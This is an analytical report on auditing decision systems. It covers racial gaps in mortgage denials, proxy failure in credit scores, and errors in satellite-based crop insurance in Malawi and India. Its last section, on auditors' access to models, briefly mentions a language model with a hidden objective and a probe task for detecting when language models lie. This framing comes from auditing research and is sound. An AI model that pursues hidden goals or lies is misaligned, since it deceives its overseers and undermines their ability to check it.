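In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo used the regulators' version of the data for 2018 and 2019. The three economists work in the Federal Reserve System, which supervises many banks. Their main sample had nearly 9 million applications for 30-year, fixed-rate loans, including government-insured loans and refinancing.

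Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. After the economists accounted for credit scores, both ratios, the underwriting system's recommendation and other details, the gap with White applicants was 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A well-known study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, which also used detailed credit information, found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues published their paper in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, with the same conclusion that unequal treatment plays a smaller role than earlier research suggested.

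"80% more likely" and "2 percentage points" are closer than they sound. The Markup's figures are odds ratios, and if *p* is the chance of a denial, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). If lenders deny 5% of White applicants, the odds are 0.053. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.095, which is a denial rate of 8.7%, or 3.7 percentage points higher.

A 5% denial rate is realistic for this comparison. Bhutta and colleagues report that lenders denied 5.1% of applications for home-purchase loans that met Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's limits and had no government insurance. This subset is close to The Markup's sample.

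| Group | The Markup's odds ratio | Gap this implies at a 5% White denial rate | Gap in the confidential file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 | 3.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Latino or Hispanic | 1.4 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Asian (with Pacific Islander in The Markup's figures) | 1.5 | 2.3 points | 1.1 points |

On this rough conversion, the gaps in the confidential file are between a third and a half the size of The Markup's. A gap of 1.5 points on a base denial rate of 5% still means Black applicants are about 30% more likely to be denied than similar White applicants.

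The same odds ratio can describe very different gaps in denial rates. If lenders denied 20% of White applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 would mean a gap of 11 percentage points. Denial rates vary widely between types of loan. American Banker reports an overall rate of 22.5% for 2025, while NCRC (2026), a coalition of community groups, gives a rate of about 7% for home purchase loans.

Odds ratios are also easy to misread when denials are common. The Markup reported that people whose debt payments took up at least half their income were nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy debt-to-income ratios. If lenders denied 5% of the healthier group, 46 times the odds would mean denying about 71% of the other group, which is about 14 times the denial rate.

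### Which missing fields matter most

Bhutta and colleagues also added the fields in stages. The table shows how much higher each group's denial rate was than that of White applicants, in percentage points.

| Fields taken into account | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Income, loan amount, co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Credit score as well | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
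| Both ratios as well | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Lender as well | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Underwriting result as well, for applications that had one | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Adding the credit score reduces the gap for Black applicants by 3.4 points, more than any other step. This is unsurprising, because Black applicants' average score was about 40 points lower than White applicants'. Adding the underwriting result after the other fields reduces the gap much less. Part of the fall in the last row comes from leaving out applications that didn't go through one of the three main systems.

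The gap in denial rates between Asian and White applicants grows when the economists account for the older fields. Asian applicants had higher incomes on average, so a simple comparison understated the gap.

The table doesn't show exactly what The Markup's result would have been with credit scores, because The Markup had the two ratios but no score, and the economists never tested that combination. The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps, because people with low scores often have high debts too. The CFPB could settle the question by running The Markup's model on the confidential file with the credit score as an extra variable. It would need to release only the results, as in remote execution.

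Blurring other fields may also change the answer. The Markup grouped together all applicants with a debt-to-income ratio of 50% or more, and found that lenders approved White applicants in this group at more than twice the rate of Black applicants. If the Black applicants tended to have higher ratios, such as 70% rather than 51%, debt would explain part of the difference. The public file has only two bands above 50%, so even a more careful analysis could not fully rule this out.

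### Using a colour-blind system to find unseen factors

Even the confidential file leaves out some of what lenders see, such as an applicant's savings and how long they have been in their job. Bhutta and colleagues used the underwriting systems to test whether such factors differ between groups.

The systems can't use race or neighbourhood, but they consider some factors that aren't in the file. If X stands for the factors in the file and u for the others, a system's recommendation depends only on X and u. So if Black and White applicants with the same X get different recommendations, u must differ between them on average.

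The systems recommended against Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than against White applicants who looked the same in the economists' data. The difference was 0.2 points for Asian applicants and zero for Hispanic applicants. So the systems used information in Black applicants' files that the economists couldn't see, and lenders may have reacted to it too. The systems rated those applicants as riskier, but this doesn't show that they were less likely to repay.

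The economists then looked at whether lenders with tougher standards had larger racial gaps:

1. They took the 100 largest lenders and measured how often each denied White applicants with a given set of recorded details. They called this the lender's strictness.
2. They estimated each lender's unexplained gap between White applicants and each other group.
3. They compared the two. Stricter lenders tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.65 (Asian applicants), 0.63 (Black applicants) and 0.5 (Hispanic applicants).

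The gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points in the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points in the least strict third. Applicants to strict lenders did not look riskier, so the difference probably came from the lenders' standards. In separate data on government-insured loans, stricter lenders had fewer borrowers who fell behind on payments. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap of 1 to 2 points overstates unequal treatment, because tough standards on unseen factors explain at least part of it.

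This is a clever use of a deployed system's output, but bias could produce a similar correlation, because a lender that often departs from the system's recommendation has more chances to treat borderline applicants unequally. The underwriting test also can't explain the gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants, since the systems' recommendations for them were almost the same as for similar White applicants.

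Lenders often give incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify as the reason for these remaining denials. Those problems might reflect the applicants' paperwork or how much help they got with it. In a national survey of people who got a mortgage, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to say that delays had forced them to redo paperwork. A lender that gives some applicants less help could therefore cause the problem it later records as a reason for denial.

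The gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points larger at "fintech" lenders, which do more of the process online. Bhutta and colleagues take this as evidence against bias by loan officers, who have less influence at these lenders. It also means that an auditor shouldn't assume a more automated lender treats people more equally.

### The industry's criticism and The Markup's reply

The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, objected in its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* that The Markup had left out credit scores and credit histories, which "form the backbone of lending decisions". It also objected that the analysis excluded government-insured loans, which help people with low scores and small deposits.

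The Markup replied in *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021). It agreed that credit scores were missing and added that the underwriting systems' decisions were too, but pointed out that the CFPB removes both from the public data. It also noted that the CFPB's own analysis had found higher denial rates for people of colour even among applicants with similar scores. The Markup said it had shown its analysis to the industry groups before publication and none had found a mistake in the calculations. It called on the CFPB to publish the missing fields, perhaps with scores in bands.

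Credit scores account for a large part of the gap in the confidential file, which supports the industry's point about them, but a gap remains, as The Markup claimed. The objection about government-insured loans is weaker. Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained gap of 2.3 points for Black applicants among home-purchase loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the largest such scheme, compared with 1.5 points among the uninsured loans.

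The public file still has one advantage because anyone can use it to examine a particular lender. Bhutta and colleagues found at least ten large lenders with unexplained gaps of 4 points or more for each of the three groups. They don't name the lenders, so a borrower or journalist can't tell from the paper which ones to avoid or investigate.

Other teams have also used the fuller records. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials* (Ky and Lim, 2022) studied conventional home-purchase loans, as The Markup had. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, 2024) looked at both access to loans and their cost. Ky and Lim work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Lewis-Faupel and Tenev at a national bank regulator. Both teams are independent of the lenders, but a newsroom or campaign group that wanted to check their results would have only the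 public file.

### Whether the credit score is a good proxy

The Markup and the Federal Reserve economists both asked whether lenders treat similar applicants differently because of race, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Both assumed that "similar" means similar on the measures lenders use, such as debt and, in the confidential file, the credit score.

This kind of test won't reveal whether one of those measures is a poor guide to repayment for some groups. The algorithm in the health-cost study had this problem, because cost understated Black patients' needs. Similarly, a lender could treat everyone with a score of 680 alike even if some were much safer borrowers than the score suggested. Bhutta and colleagues say their paper doesn't address whether lenders are justified in using each factor.

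To test the score, a researcher would compare it with what borrowers later repaid, but HMDA records stop at the lender's decision. The economists had public data on late payments for some government-insured loans, but they could match these only to lenders, not to individual applications, so they couldn't compare borrowers of different races who had the same score.

Linking the two sets of records would help, but would cover only people who got a loan. This is the selective labels problem again, and it affects the most important cases, because a score that is too harsh on good borrowers keeps them out of the data. Researchers could look at whether rejected applicants kept up with other debts, such as car loans. That is only a proxy for how they would have handled a mortgage, and it would still miss people with few debts.

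Comparing average default rates between groups can mislead too. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a default risk below 5%. If most approved applicants in one group have a risk of 1% and most in another have a risk of 4%, the second group will default more often even though both faced the same rule. It is more useful to compare people in each group who were only just approved, but they are hard to identify without the lender's risk estimates.

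### Noise in credit records

A credit score that is right on average can also fail some groups if it contains more random error for them. Scoring models have less data on people with short credit histories or few accounts.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of applicants each contain 50 safe borrowers with a 2% chance of default and 50 risky ones with a 10% chance. A lender approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 5%. Group A has long credit histories, so the score separates safe from risky borrowers perfectly, but Group B has short histories, and the score classifies only 60% of its applicants correctly.

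| Group and score | Safe borrowers | Risky borrowers | Average risk | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high score | 50 | 0 | 2% | Yes |
| A, low score | 0 | 50 | 10% | No |
| B, high score | 30 | 20 | 5.2% | No |
| B, low score | 20 | 30 | 6.8% | No |

The lender knows the correct average risk in every row and applies the same limit to everyone, so it would pass both a calibration test and a test for unequal treatment. Yet it refuses loans to all 50 safe borrowers in group B. Because nobody in that group gets a loan, the lender will never have repayment records that reveal the mistake.

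Noise doesn't always work against a group. If the limit were 7%, the lender would approve everyone in group B, including the 50 risky borrowers. Noise does the most harm when a group's average applicant narrowly fails to qualify, because the lender can't tell the good applicants from the rest.

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson studied this problem in a 2021 working paper, *How Costly Is Noise?*, which Bhutta and colleagues cite as evidence on a cause of racial gaps that their own method doesn't cover. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants. They traced most of the difference to the credit records rather than the scoring models, so a better algorithm trained on the same records would do little to fix it. They also estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the difference in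 approval rates for disadvantaged groups.

That last figure comes from a model of how lenders would respond to better information, so it is less certain than the finding about precision. But it shows how much a test for unequal treatment can miss. Bhutta and colleagues find that credit scores and other risk factors account for most of the gap in denials. If Blattner and Nelson are right, poor data causes part of the gap that those factors explain. Better records, such as a history of rent payments, might then help more applicants than stricter enforcement against lenders would.

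### The 2026 rules on credit data and discrimination

Small-business lending has no equivalent of the mortgage records. In 2010 Congress ordered the CFPB to create one, and in 2023 the agency issued a rule covering lenders that make at least 100 small-business loans a year. In November 2025 it proposed to raise the threshold to 1,000 loans a year, exclude loans to farms and drop several fields, including the price of the loan and the reasons for a denial.

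The CFPB adopted a scaled-back rule in 2026, and lenders will start collecting data in 2028. The agency had argued in its proposal that starting with the largest lenders and the most basic information would reduce costs and avoid disrupting credit to small businesses, and that it could expand the rule later. Community and consumer groups objected that people can't detect discrimination by lenders that don't have to report, and that prices and denial reasons are among the most useful information for detecting it.

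The CFPB has also put off deciding how much of the data to publish. The confidential file may not settle the argument either, because even the 2023 rule did not require lenders to report credit scores. If researchers find a racial gap, lenders can make the same objection the Mortgage Bankers Association made to The Markup, and regulators will have no credit scores to check it against.

In April 2026 the CFPB also changed Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For decades, the regulation had recognised claims of disparate impact, in which a lender applies the same policy to everyone but the policy harms one group more and the lender can't justify it. The CFPB says the Act's wording covers intentional discrimination and doesn't support claims based only on effects. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside the CFPB* (2026) reports that consumer groups have sued, arguing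 that the new rule departs drastically from decades of interpretation and enforcement.

The change matters for proxy failure because a credit score that works badly for one group is a problem of disparate impact, which can occur without anyone at the lender intending it or even knowing the applicant's race. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, so mortgage applicants may still be able to bring them, but that law doesn't cover ordinary business loans or credit cards. Lenders in those markets now have less legal reason to check whether their scores work equally well for everyone, and outside researchers have very little public data for checking this themselves.

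## Agriculture: what can be tested when field measurements are scarce?

Unlike a lender, which knows which borrowers repaid, a crop insurer often has no record of what its customers harvested, because checking a claim on a small farm can cost more than the claim is worth. Many insurers in poorer countries therefore sell index insurance, which pays every insured farmer in an area when an index, such as seasonal rainfall or a satellite estimate of crop yield, crosses a set level. It is cheap to run, and farmers can't raise their payout by neglecting their crops or exaggerating a loss. It can also help the households that buy it. Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Advances in modeling and sensors can help farmers and insurers manage risk* cites a Kenyan programme whose customers cut "painful coping strategies", such as skipping meals, by 40–80% compared with uninsured households.

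### Basis risk

Basis risk is the gap between what index insurance pays and what the farmer loses. Flatnes, Carter and Mercovich (2018), in *Improving the quality of index insurance with a satellite-based conditional audit contract*, divide it into two parts. The first comes from losses that affect only one farmer, such as a crop eaten by deer, which no area-wide index could detect. The second, which they call design risk, is that the index misses a loss shared by the whole area, and a better index could fix this. They cite a study of 270 weather-based insurance products in India, which paid only 12% on average when a sub-district lost its entire crop.

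Suppose a policy costs a farmer $100 a year and pays $200 if less than 300 mm of rain falls during the season.

| Year | Rain | Value of harvest | Payout | Income after insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: normal rain | 450 mm | $500 | $0 | $400 |
| 2: drought | 250 mm | $250 | $200 | $350 |
| 3: dry spell while the grain forms | 320 mm | $150 | $0 | $50 |
| 4: little rain, but at the right times | 280 mm | $500 | $200 | $600 |

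The farmer had two bad harvests and received two payouts that added up to exactly what the policy cost, so the insurer's totals show no problem. But in the worst year the farmer ended up with $50 instead of the $150 they would have had without insurance. This is a proxy failure, because the policy tracked rainfall accurately every year but did not protect the farmer from the worst harvest. To find it, a researcher needs the harvest and the payout for each year.

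### The drought that Malawi's insurance missed

In 2015 the government of Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an insurer affiliated with the African Union. The policy would pay the government, which would use the money to help people short of food. Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report for the charity ActionAid, describes how ARC's model, Africa RiskView, decides on a payout:

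1. It uses satellite estimates of rainfall to check whether a reference crop, in this case maize, got the water it needed while it was growing.
2. Where the crop fell short, it uses fixed information about how vulnerable households are to estimate how many people the drought affected.
3. It converts that number into the cost of helping them.
4. The insurer pays if the cost exceeds a threshold in the contract.

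Malawi paid a $4.7 million premium. It would receive up to $30 million, calculated as a share of the cost above $58.58 million, which corresponded to 1.39 million people.

The harvest failed, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of emergency. The model found almost nothing wrong.

| Estimate | People |
|---|---|
| Africa RiskView's first result | 20,594 |
| Number needed for a payout | 1.39 million |
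| Africa RiskView after a correction | About 2 million |
| Assessment by the government, UN agencies and charities, May 2016 | 6.5 million |

The model also put its 20,594 people in the central region, whereas field studies found the worst hunger in the south.

African Risk Capacity (2016) reports that it looked for the error first in the satellite rainfall data, which agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges. It then carried out fieldwork and household surveys with Malawian researchers, who found that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model assumed a variety that takes 120 to 140 days. Later rain can still save some slow-growing maize after a dry spell, but 90-day maize has less time to recover. According to Reeves, the researchers estimated that 60% of the maize was the fast-growing kind. Correcting the assumption about maize variety alone raised the model's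 count about a hundredfold.

ARC and the government had agreed on the original assumption, and ARC told Reeves that no data on the switch were available at the time. Another reason, according to an interim ARC analysis, may have been that the people setting up the model had concentrated on matching past droughts. A model that matches past droughts can still fail in a new one if farmers have changed what they plant.

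Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August. ARC announced a payout of about $8.1 million in November, and the money arrived in January 2017. It covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the emergency. ARC had no set procedure for reviewing a payout decision, and accounts of those months differ. A senior official told Reeves that ARC had refused a review, so the government took its case to ARC's board. ARC said there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop.

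ARC also rejected ActionAid's findings, VOA reported, and maintains that the model itself is sound. Reeves argues that it has deeper gaps because it leaves out rising food prices and the damage from the previous year's floods and drought. The difference between 2 million and 6.5 million doesn't show who is right, because the model estimates how many people one season's drought affected, while the assessment counted everyone who would need food, whatever the cause.

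GFDRR (2017), a later technical note from a disaster-risk fund run by the World Bank, tested how much changing the model's inputs affected its results for Malawi and two other countries. This kind of test can show an insurer that the maize variety matters, but someone still has to ask farmers which variety they planted.

Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season but later rejoined. *Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity Payment Process* (Charlot and Mwamlima, 2024) used surveys and interviews with officials and recipients to study a payout for 2021–22.

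### How India estimates a village's harvest

India's national crop insurance scheme, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), is far larger. Since 2016 it has insured more than 924 million applications and paid claims on over 263 million, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026), the government's press office. The scheme's main index is the average yield of a crop in an insurance unit, usually a village or a small group of villages.

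Officials traditionally measure a unit's average yield with crop-cutting experiments. They choose fields at random, mark out a small plot in each, harvest it and weigh the crop. *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026) reports that a unit generally needs 8 to 24 cuts per crop, and that India carries out more than a million a year.

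In 2023 the government introduced YES-TECH, which estimates yields from satellite and weather data. An answer to the Parliament of India set its weight at 30% for rice (paddy) and wheat, with crop cuts supplying the rest. If the model estimates 1,000 kg per hectare and the crop cuts average 800 kg, the official yield is 860 kg. Madhya Pradesh, a large state in central India, instead gives the model a weight of 100%. For soybeans, which farmers there grow in the monsoon season, the process works like this:

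1. Analysts use satellite images to map where farmers have planted soybeans. Field workers check the crops at marked points, of which the state had about 131,000 in August 2025.
2. For every two weeks of the season, analysts collect rainfall and satellite measures of the crop. They rely on radar, because clouds block ordinary images during the monsoon.
3. A machine-learning model, trained on earlier years' satellite data and crop-cut yields, estimates this year's yield for each unit.
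4. A national remote-sensing centre and a state committee review the estimates, and insurers use the approved figures to calculate claims.

For wheat, the state also uses a "semi-physical" model, which estimates how much sunlight the plants absorb and how much of it they turn into grain. Mahaur and Khurana note that such models don't need past yields but can miss damage when the leaves stay green.

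The payout depends on two yields:

claim = (threshold yield − actual yield) / threshold yield × sum insured.

The actual yield is this season's estimate. The threshold is the average of the best five of the past seven years, multiplied by a percentage the state sets. In an example from Mahaur and Khurana, the threshold is 999 kg per hectare, the actual yield is 750 kg and the sum insured is ₹42,000, so the claim is about ₹10,470 per hectare. If the model had put the yield 20% too high, at 900 kg, the claim would have fallen by 60%, to about ₹4,160. Insurers' remote-sensing teams told Mahaur and Khurana that errors of 20–30% were possible.

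### Falling claims in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha

Between 2018 and 2024, claims paid in these three districts of Madhya Pradesh fell from ₹2.18 billion to ₹552 million for the monsoon season and from ₹1.1 billion to ₹93 million for the winter season, according to the environmental magazine Down To Earth (2026). Free Press Journal's *Over 200 Tractors Hit Roads As Farmers Rally Against Satellite-Based Crop Surveys* (2026) describes protests across the state over satellite surveys and unpaid claims.

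Mahaur and Khurana, of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaign group in Delhi, spoke to about 50 farmers in 13 villages. Some described soybean plants that looked healthy from above but had empty pods, and a local agriculture officer confirmed several such cases. Others complained that officials no longer visit their fields and that they don't know whom to ask about a claim. District officials mentioned two neighbours with fields of the same size who received ₹40,000 and ₹60,000. Under the formula, fields of the same size and crop in the same unit should get the same amount. The neighbours' fields may have been in different units, but nobody had explained this to the farmers.

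These complaints deserve an answer, but the fall in payouts doesn't show that the model is wrong. There are several other possible reasons for it:

- **Better harvests.** State officials say losses have been smaller since 2022, although farmers disagree.
- **Less cheating.** Small farmers and district officials said that large farmers used to influence crop cuts so that yields looked low and claims came out high.
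- **Lower thresholds.** False low yields in the past also bring down the threshold. In Mahaur and Khurana's second example, the actual yield is still 750 kg, but earlier under-reporting has cut the threshold to 762 kg. The claim is less than ₹700 per hectare.
- **Fewer insured fields.** The district figures are totals, so they would fall if farmers insured less land.

The timing also raises doubts about blaming satellites. *YES-TECH for crop loss estimation*, a set of Centre for Science and Environment slides on the state's system, shows that soybean claims per insured hectare fell by 78% across the state between 2020 and 2021. The state began using satellite estimates only in 2022.

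Mahaur and Khurana conclude that false yields in the past are the main reason for the low claims, and recommend that other states move gradually towards a weight of 100%. Their evidence for the cause comes mostly from interviews, including with insurers, who save money when claims fall. The explanations given by insurers and state officials also partly conflict. Insurers say past yields were too low and the model is now closer to the truth, while state officials say the model was trained on those same yields and reproduces their errors. If every past figure was 20% too low, the threshold and the model's estimate would both be 20% too low, and the claim would not change. The insurers' explanation works only if the model corrected the false figures, or if the cheating was worse in some years and places than in others.

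Payment has become faster, according to Mahaur and Khurana, and some rice farmers had claims paid for the first time in years. But IANS's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026) reports that farmers in Madhya Pradesh received their payments for the 2025 monsoon season in July 2026, about nine months after the season ended.

### Comparing the model with crop cuts

A better test compares the model's estimate with crop cuts from the same unit in the same season. The slides do this for thousands of units:

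| Crop | Units | Model within 20% of crop cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigated wheat, winter 2023–24 | 21,086 | 67% |
| Chickpeas, winter 2023–24 | 7,873 | 65% |
| Irrigated rice, monsoon 2024 | 4,941 | 47% |
| Soybeans, monsoon 2024 | 5,266 | 30% |
| Soybeans in Sehore and three other districts | 1,398 | 20% |
| Soybeans in Vidisha, Bhopal and Raisen | 391 | 7% |

The wheat result fits the claim in ICRISAT's *Yield Estimation using Technology (YES-TECH)* that satellite forecasts in pilot projects agreed with crop cuts for wheat and mustard. But agreement is poor for soybeans, especially in the districts where farmers are protesting.

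Chance explains little of this. Suppose soybean yields vary between plots in a unit with a standard deviation of 50% of the average, which is a lot. The average of eight honestly measured crop cuts would still be within 20% of the unit's true yield about three-quarters of the time. So the model, the crop cuts, or both must often be badly wrong.

The errors also go in opposite directions. The two figures differ by more than 40% in one direction in about half the units around Sehore, and by more than 40% in the other direction in 61% of those around Vidisha and Bhopal. The slides don't label which direction means that the model was higher, but in one of the two areas it must have underestimated many yields relative to the crop cuts. Its estimates there probably led to larger claims for farmers than the crop cuts would have.

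Crop cuts can't settle who is right while people have reasons to falsify them. District officials said some farmers understate yields to get insurance money, while others overstate them to claim more under a state scheme that compensates for low prices. Even honest officials may cut a different field because they can't reach the selected one, or estimate the yield by eye when they run out of time before the harvest. The district officials also said that field checks for the satellite system sometimes become a formality to meet targets.

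A fair test would need new crop cuts from randomly chosen plots, with locations recorded and a farmers' representative and the insurer present. The state would have to finalize the model's estimates before the harvest and keep the new cuts out of the model's training data. The state already does 300 to 400 special crop cuts in major growing districts, which could be a starting point. Experts at a discussion reported in Down To Earth's *Can technology make India's crop insurance payouts more accurate* also called for independent assessment of the estimates.

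This is urgent because the state plans to train future models on yields that YES-TECH has estimated. Officials expect this to make claims more accurate. It would make the model agree better with its own records, but without fresh field measurements nobody would know whether those records were right. The slides also describe using the model to correct "biased" crop cuts, which would make the two sources agree whether or not either was accurate.

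### Audits when farmers dispute the satellite

Measuring every unit every year is expensive, so Flatnes and colleagues asked whether insurers could measure only when farmers object. In their proposed contract, a satellite index sets the usual payout. If farmers think it is far too low, they can request an audit, in which someone measures the area's yields. The rule is:

- if actual loss − satellite payout > δ, pay the actual loss
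- otherwise, pay what the satellite index gives

Here δ (delta) is the smallest gap between an area's loss and the payout it is due that justifies an audit. If δ is 15% of a normal harvest, an area that lost 40% but was due only 15% would get an audit and then the full 40%. If it was due 30%, the gap would be too small for an audit, and it would get just the 30%. To discourage needless requests, farmers would pay for any audit that didn't support their claim.

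The team tested the idea on past harvests. In 2013 it asked 323 Tanzanian rice farmers to recall their yields from 2003 to 2012, and grouped them into ten zones. This gave 74 cases in which at least ten farmers remembered the same zone's harvest in the same year. Satellite measures of plant growth explained 42% of the variation in these yields. The measures missed only 3 of the 25 cases in which a zone lost more than 5%. But in the four cases where a zone lost more than 25%, the measures never predicted a loss above 20%.

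One possible reason is that a rice plant short of water stops making grain before its leaves are damaged. Satellite images would then show a healthy crop. Indian farmers describe a similar problem with soybean plants that look healthy but have empty pods.

The researchers then simulated how many farmers would be better off with each type of contract:

| Contract | Farmers who would benefit |
|---|---|
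| Measure yields every year | 16% |
| Satellite only | 27% (22% in the paper's abstract) |
| Satellite with audits on request | 36% |

Measuring every year ranks last because farmers pay for it through their premiums. The audit contract ranks first because it adds the cost of measurement only when a large loss is at stake.

These figures are probably optimistic. Nobody carried out a real audit, and the simulation assumes that farmers know their zone's average yield perfectly. The team also tested the satellite formula on the same years they used to choose it. The rice fields were close together, and a satellite may do worse where small fields of different crops are mixed. Still, the study gives a good reason to write an audit into the contract. Malawi's contract had no such clause, and the country waited months for a survey that found the error.

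Audits on request would give researchers real measurements, but the labels would be selective, because nobody would request an audit after an overly generous payout. Researchers would still need some random audits to estimate the model's overall accuracy.

### Asking farmers which years were bad

Farmers' memories are a cheaper source of evidence. In *Building Farmer Resilience Through Responsible Insurance*, a Columbia University student report from May 2026, Aguilar Rocha, Dai and colleagues argue that insurers track the wrong figures, focusing on premiums and average payouts while farmers care about what happened in the worst year. The report draws on interviews at 18 institutions and on earlier work in several countries.

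Its direct comparison of payouts with farmers' memories comes from Ethiopia. Researchers calculated when an index for one area would have paid between 1983 and 2020, and compared those years with the ones farmers remembered as bad. Only about half the payout years matched. The index would have paid nothing in 1991, 1994, 2002 and 2009, which farmers ranked as severe, and would have paid in 2004, 2012, 2016 and 2017, which they did not consider bad. In bad years, the payouts farmers expected exceeded the index's by an average of 32% of the maximum payout.

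In Rwanda, where the insurance uses average yields, researchers tested whether farmers' memories, yield records and satellite data ranked the same years as bad. For each source, they divided a year's rank by the number of years covered, so the worst of eight years scores 12.5%. All three sources ranked 2019 as the worst year. If the rankings covered the same eight years and were independent, they would agree on the worst year about one time in 64. The sources disagreed about some of the other years, so the check supports the data on the worst season more than on moderately bad ones. It doesn't show whether farmers got enough money in 2019.

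In Zambia, the agriculture ministry asked focus groups in about 1,000 villages to rank past years by their losses. Aguilar Rocha and colleagues write that satellite indices adjusted to fit these rankings outperformed indices that experts had built in the usual way, but they don't say how they measured performance. If they measured agreement with the farmers' rankings, the adjusted indices had an unfair advantage, and a proper test would use villages or years left out of the adjustment. They also report that after a 2022 drought, insured Zambian farmers received only about a third of what they had paid in premiums. When a pilot there grew into a national programme, about 75% of farmers surveyed didn't know they had insurance.

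Farmers forget, and may remember a year as bad because of illness or low prices. They also have a reason to exaggerate if they know their answers will affect future payouts. But asking them can reveal a missed disaster without access to the insurer's records, and it doesn't cost much. Planning for a survey in Nigeria suggested that 60 to 100 focus groups would be enough.

### What stops researchers from linking farm records

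The satellite images themselves are often not the obstacle. Madhya Pradesh uses free European ones, which any outsider can download. What outsiders lack is the information to go with them. Vedamurthy, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking AI's Potential in Agriculture*, describe several gaps in India:

- **Plot identifiers.** India has no consistent national code for farms and crops, so researchers can't easily link soil, weather and yield records. Crop cuts often lack a reliable link to the land register, which makes it hard to match them with the right part of a satellite image.
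- **Satellite products.** The government largely restricts its high-resolution crop monitoring to its own agencies.
- **Consent.** A data protection law gives farmers rights over their data, but there is little practical guidance on how to ask for consent or record it. Agencies therefore leave much of the detailed data unused.
- **Access.** Researchers face unclear approval procedures, and rules differ between states.

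AgriStack, a national system of digital farm records, may close the first gap. By 2024–25, India had mapped 253 million plots and issued 60 million farmer IDs. However, linking a person's land, crops and insurance makes re-identification easier. A researcher checking YES-TECH needs a plot's location, crop and yield, but not its owner's identity. Even these details can identify a farmer to anyone who knows the village, so exact locations may have to stay in a secure environment.

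The United States has better farm records but stricter limits on disclosing them. Section 1619 of the 2008 farm bill bars the Department of Agriculture, its contractors and others who work with it from disclosing the information about land and farming practices that farmers provide to take part in its programmes, or the department's maps of that land. An outside researcher who wanted to compare an insurance index with individual farms' yields couldn't simply request the records, and removing the names wouldn't be enough if the file still showed the farms' fields.

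Exceptions in Section 1619 allow the department to release statistics that don't identify a farmer or a particular site, so it could offer remote execution. The department may also disclose a farmer's records if the farmer agrees, but it can't make that agreement a condition of joining a programme. Researchers could recruit volunteers, as Worker Info Exchange did with Uber drivers, though they would run the same risk of attracting mostly people who are unhappy.

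## Is access to the model worth more than access to data?

Outsiders often get access to either a system or the records of what it did, but not both. Rotterdam released its welfare model but withheld the results of its investigations, while Sweden's supervisory body released investigation results without the model. Researchers who can negotiate for only one need to know which they would learn more from.

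Some auditors think sending inputs to a system and reading its answers is too weak a test, and that they need to see how it works inside. Others care more about records of its use, because many problems appear only once the system is making decisions about real people.

### Levels of model access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and see the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as the weights it learned in training and the intermediate values it calculates for each answer. Grey-box access falls in between and might include documentation or the raw score behind a yes-or-no answer.

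According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a company's own staff typically have white-box access, auditors it trusts have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers and campaign groups usually have only black-box access. Even that is optimistic for welfare and hospital systems, because the public can't send them test cases.

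Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite an exercise in which a team with a language model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. This seems to support Casper and colleagues' argument, but the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the exercise doesn't show which of them made the difference.

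On the other side, Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment, as users and data change. In the health-cost study, researchers found the failure using scores and medical records, without the vendor's formula.

### Varying access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each resource helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and gave each probe a different combination of three things:

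- **Access.** A neural network turns an input into an answer through several "hidden" layers of intermediate values. The least informed probes saw only the answer. Others also saw the raw score or word probabilities, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data.** This was the number of queries to the model, or the number of its replies.
- **Computing power.** This was the size of the probe.

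They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks:

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do the model's predictions differ, on average, between two groups? | Does the answer really belong to another query? | Did the model lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models (24 to 72 billion parameters) |
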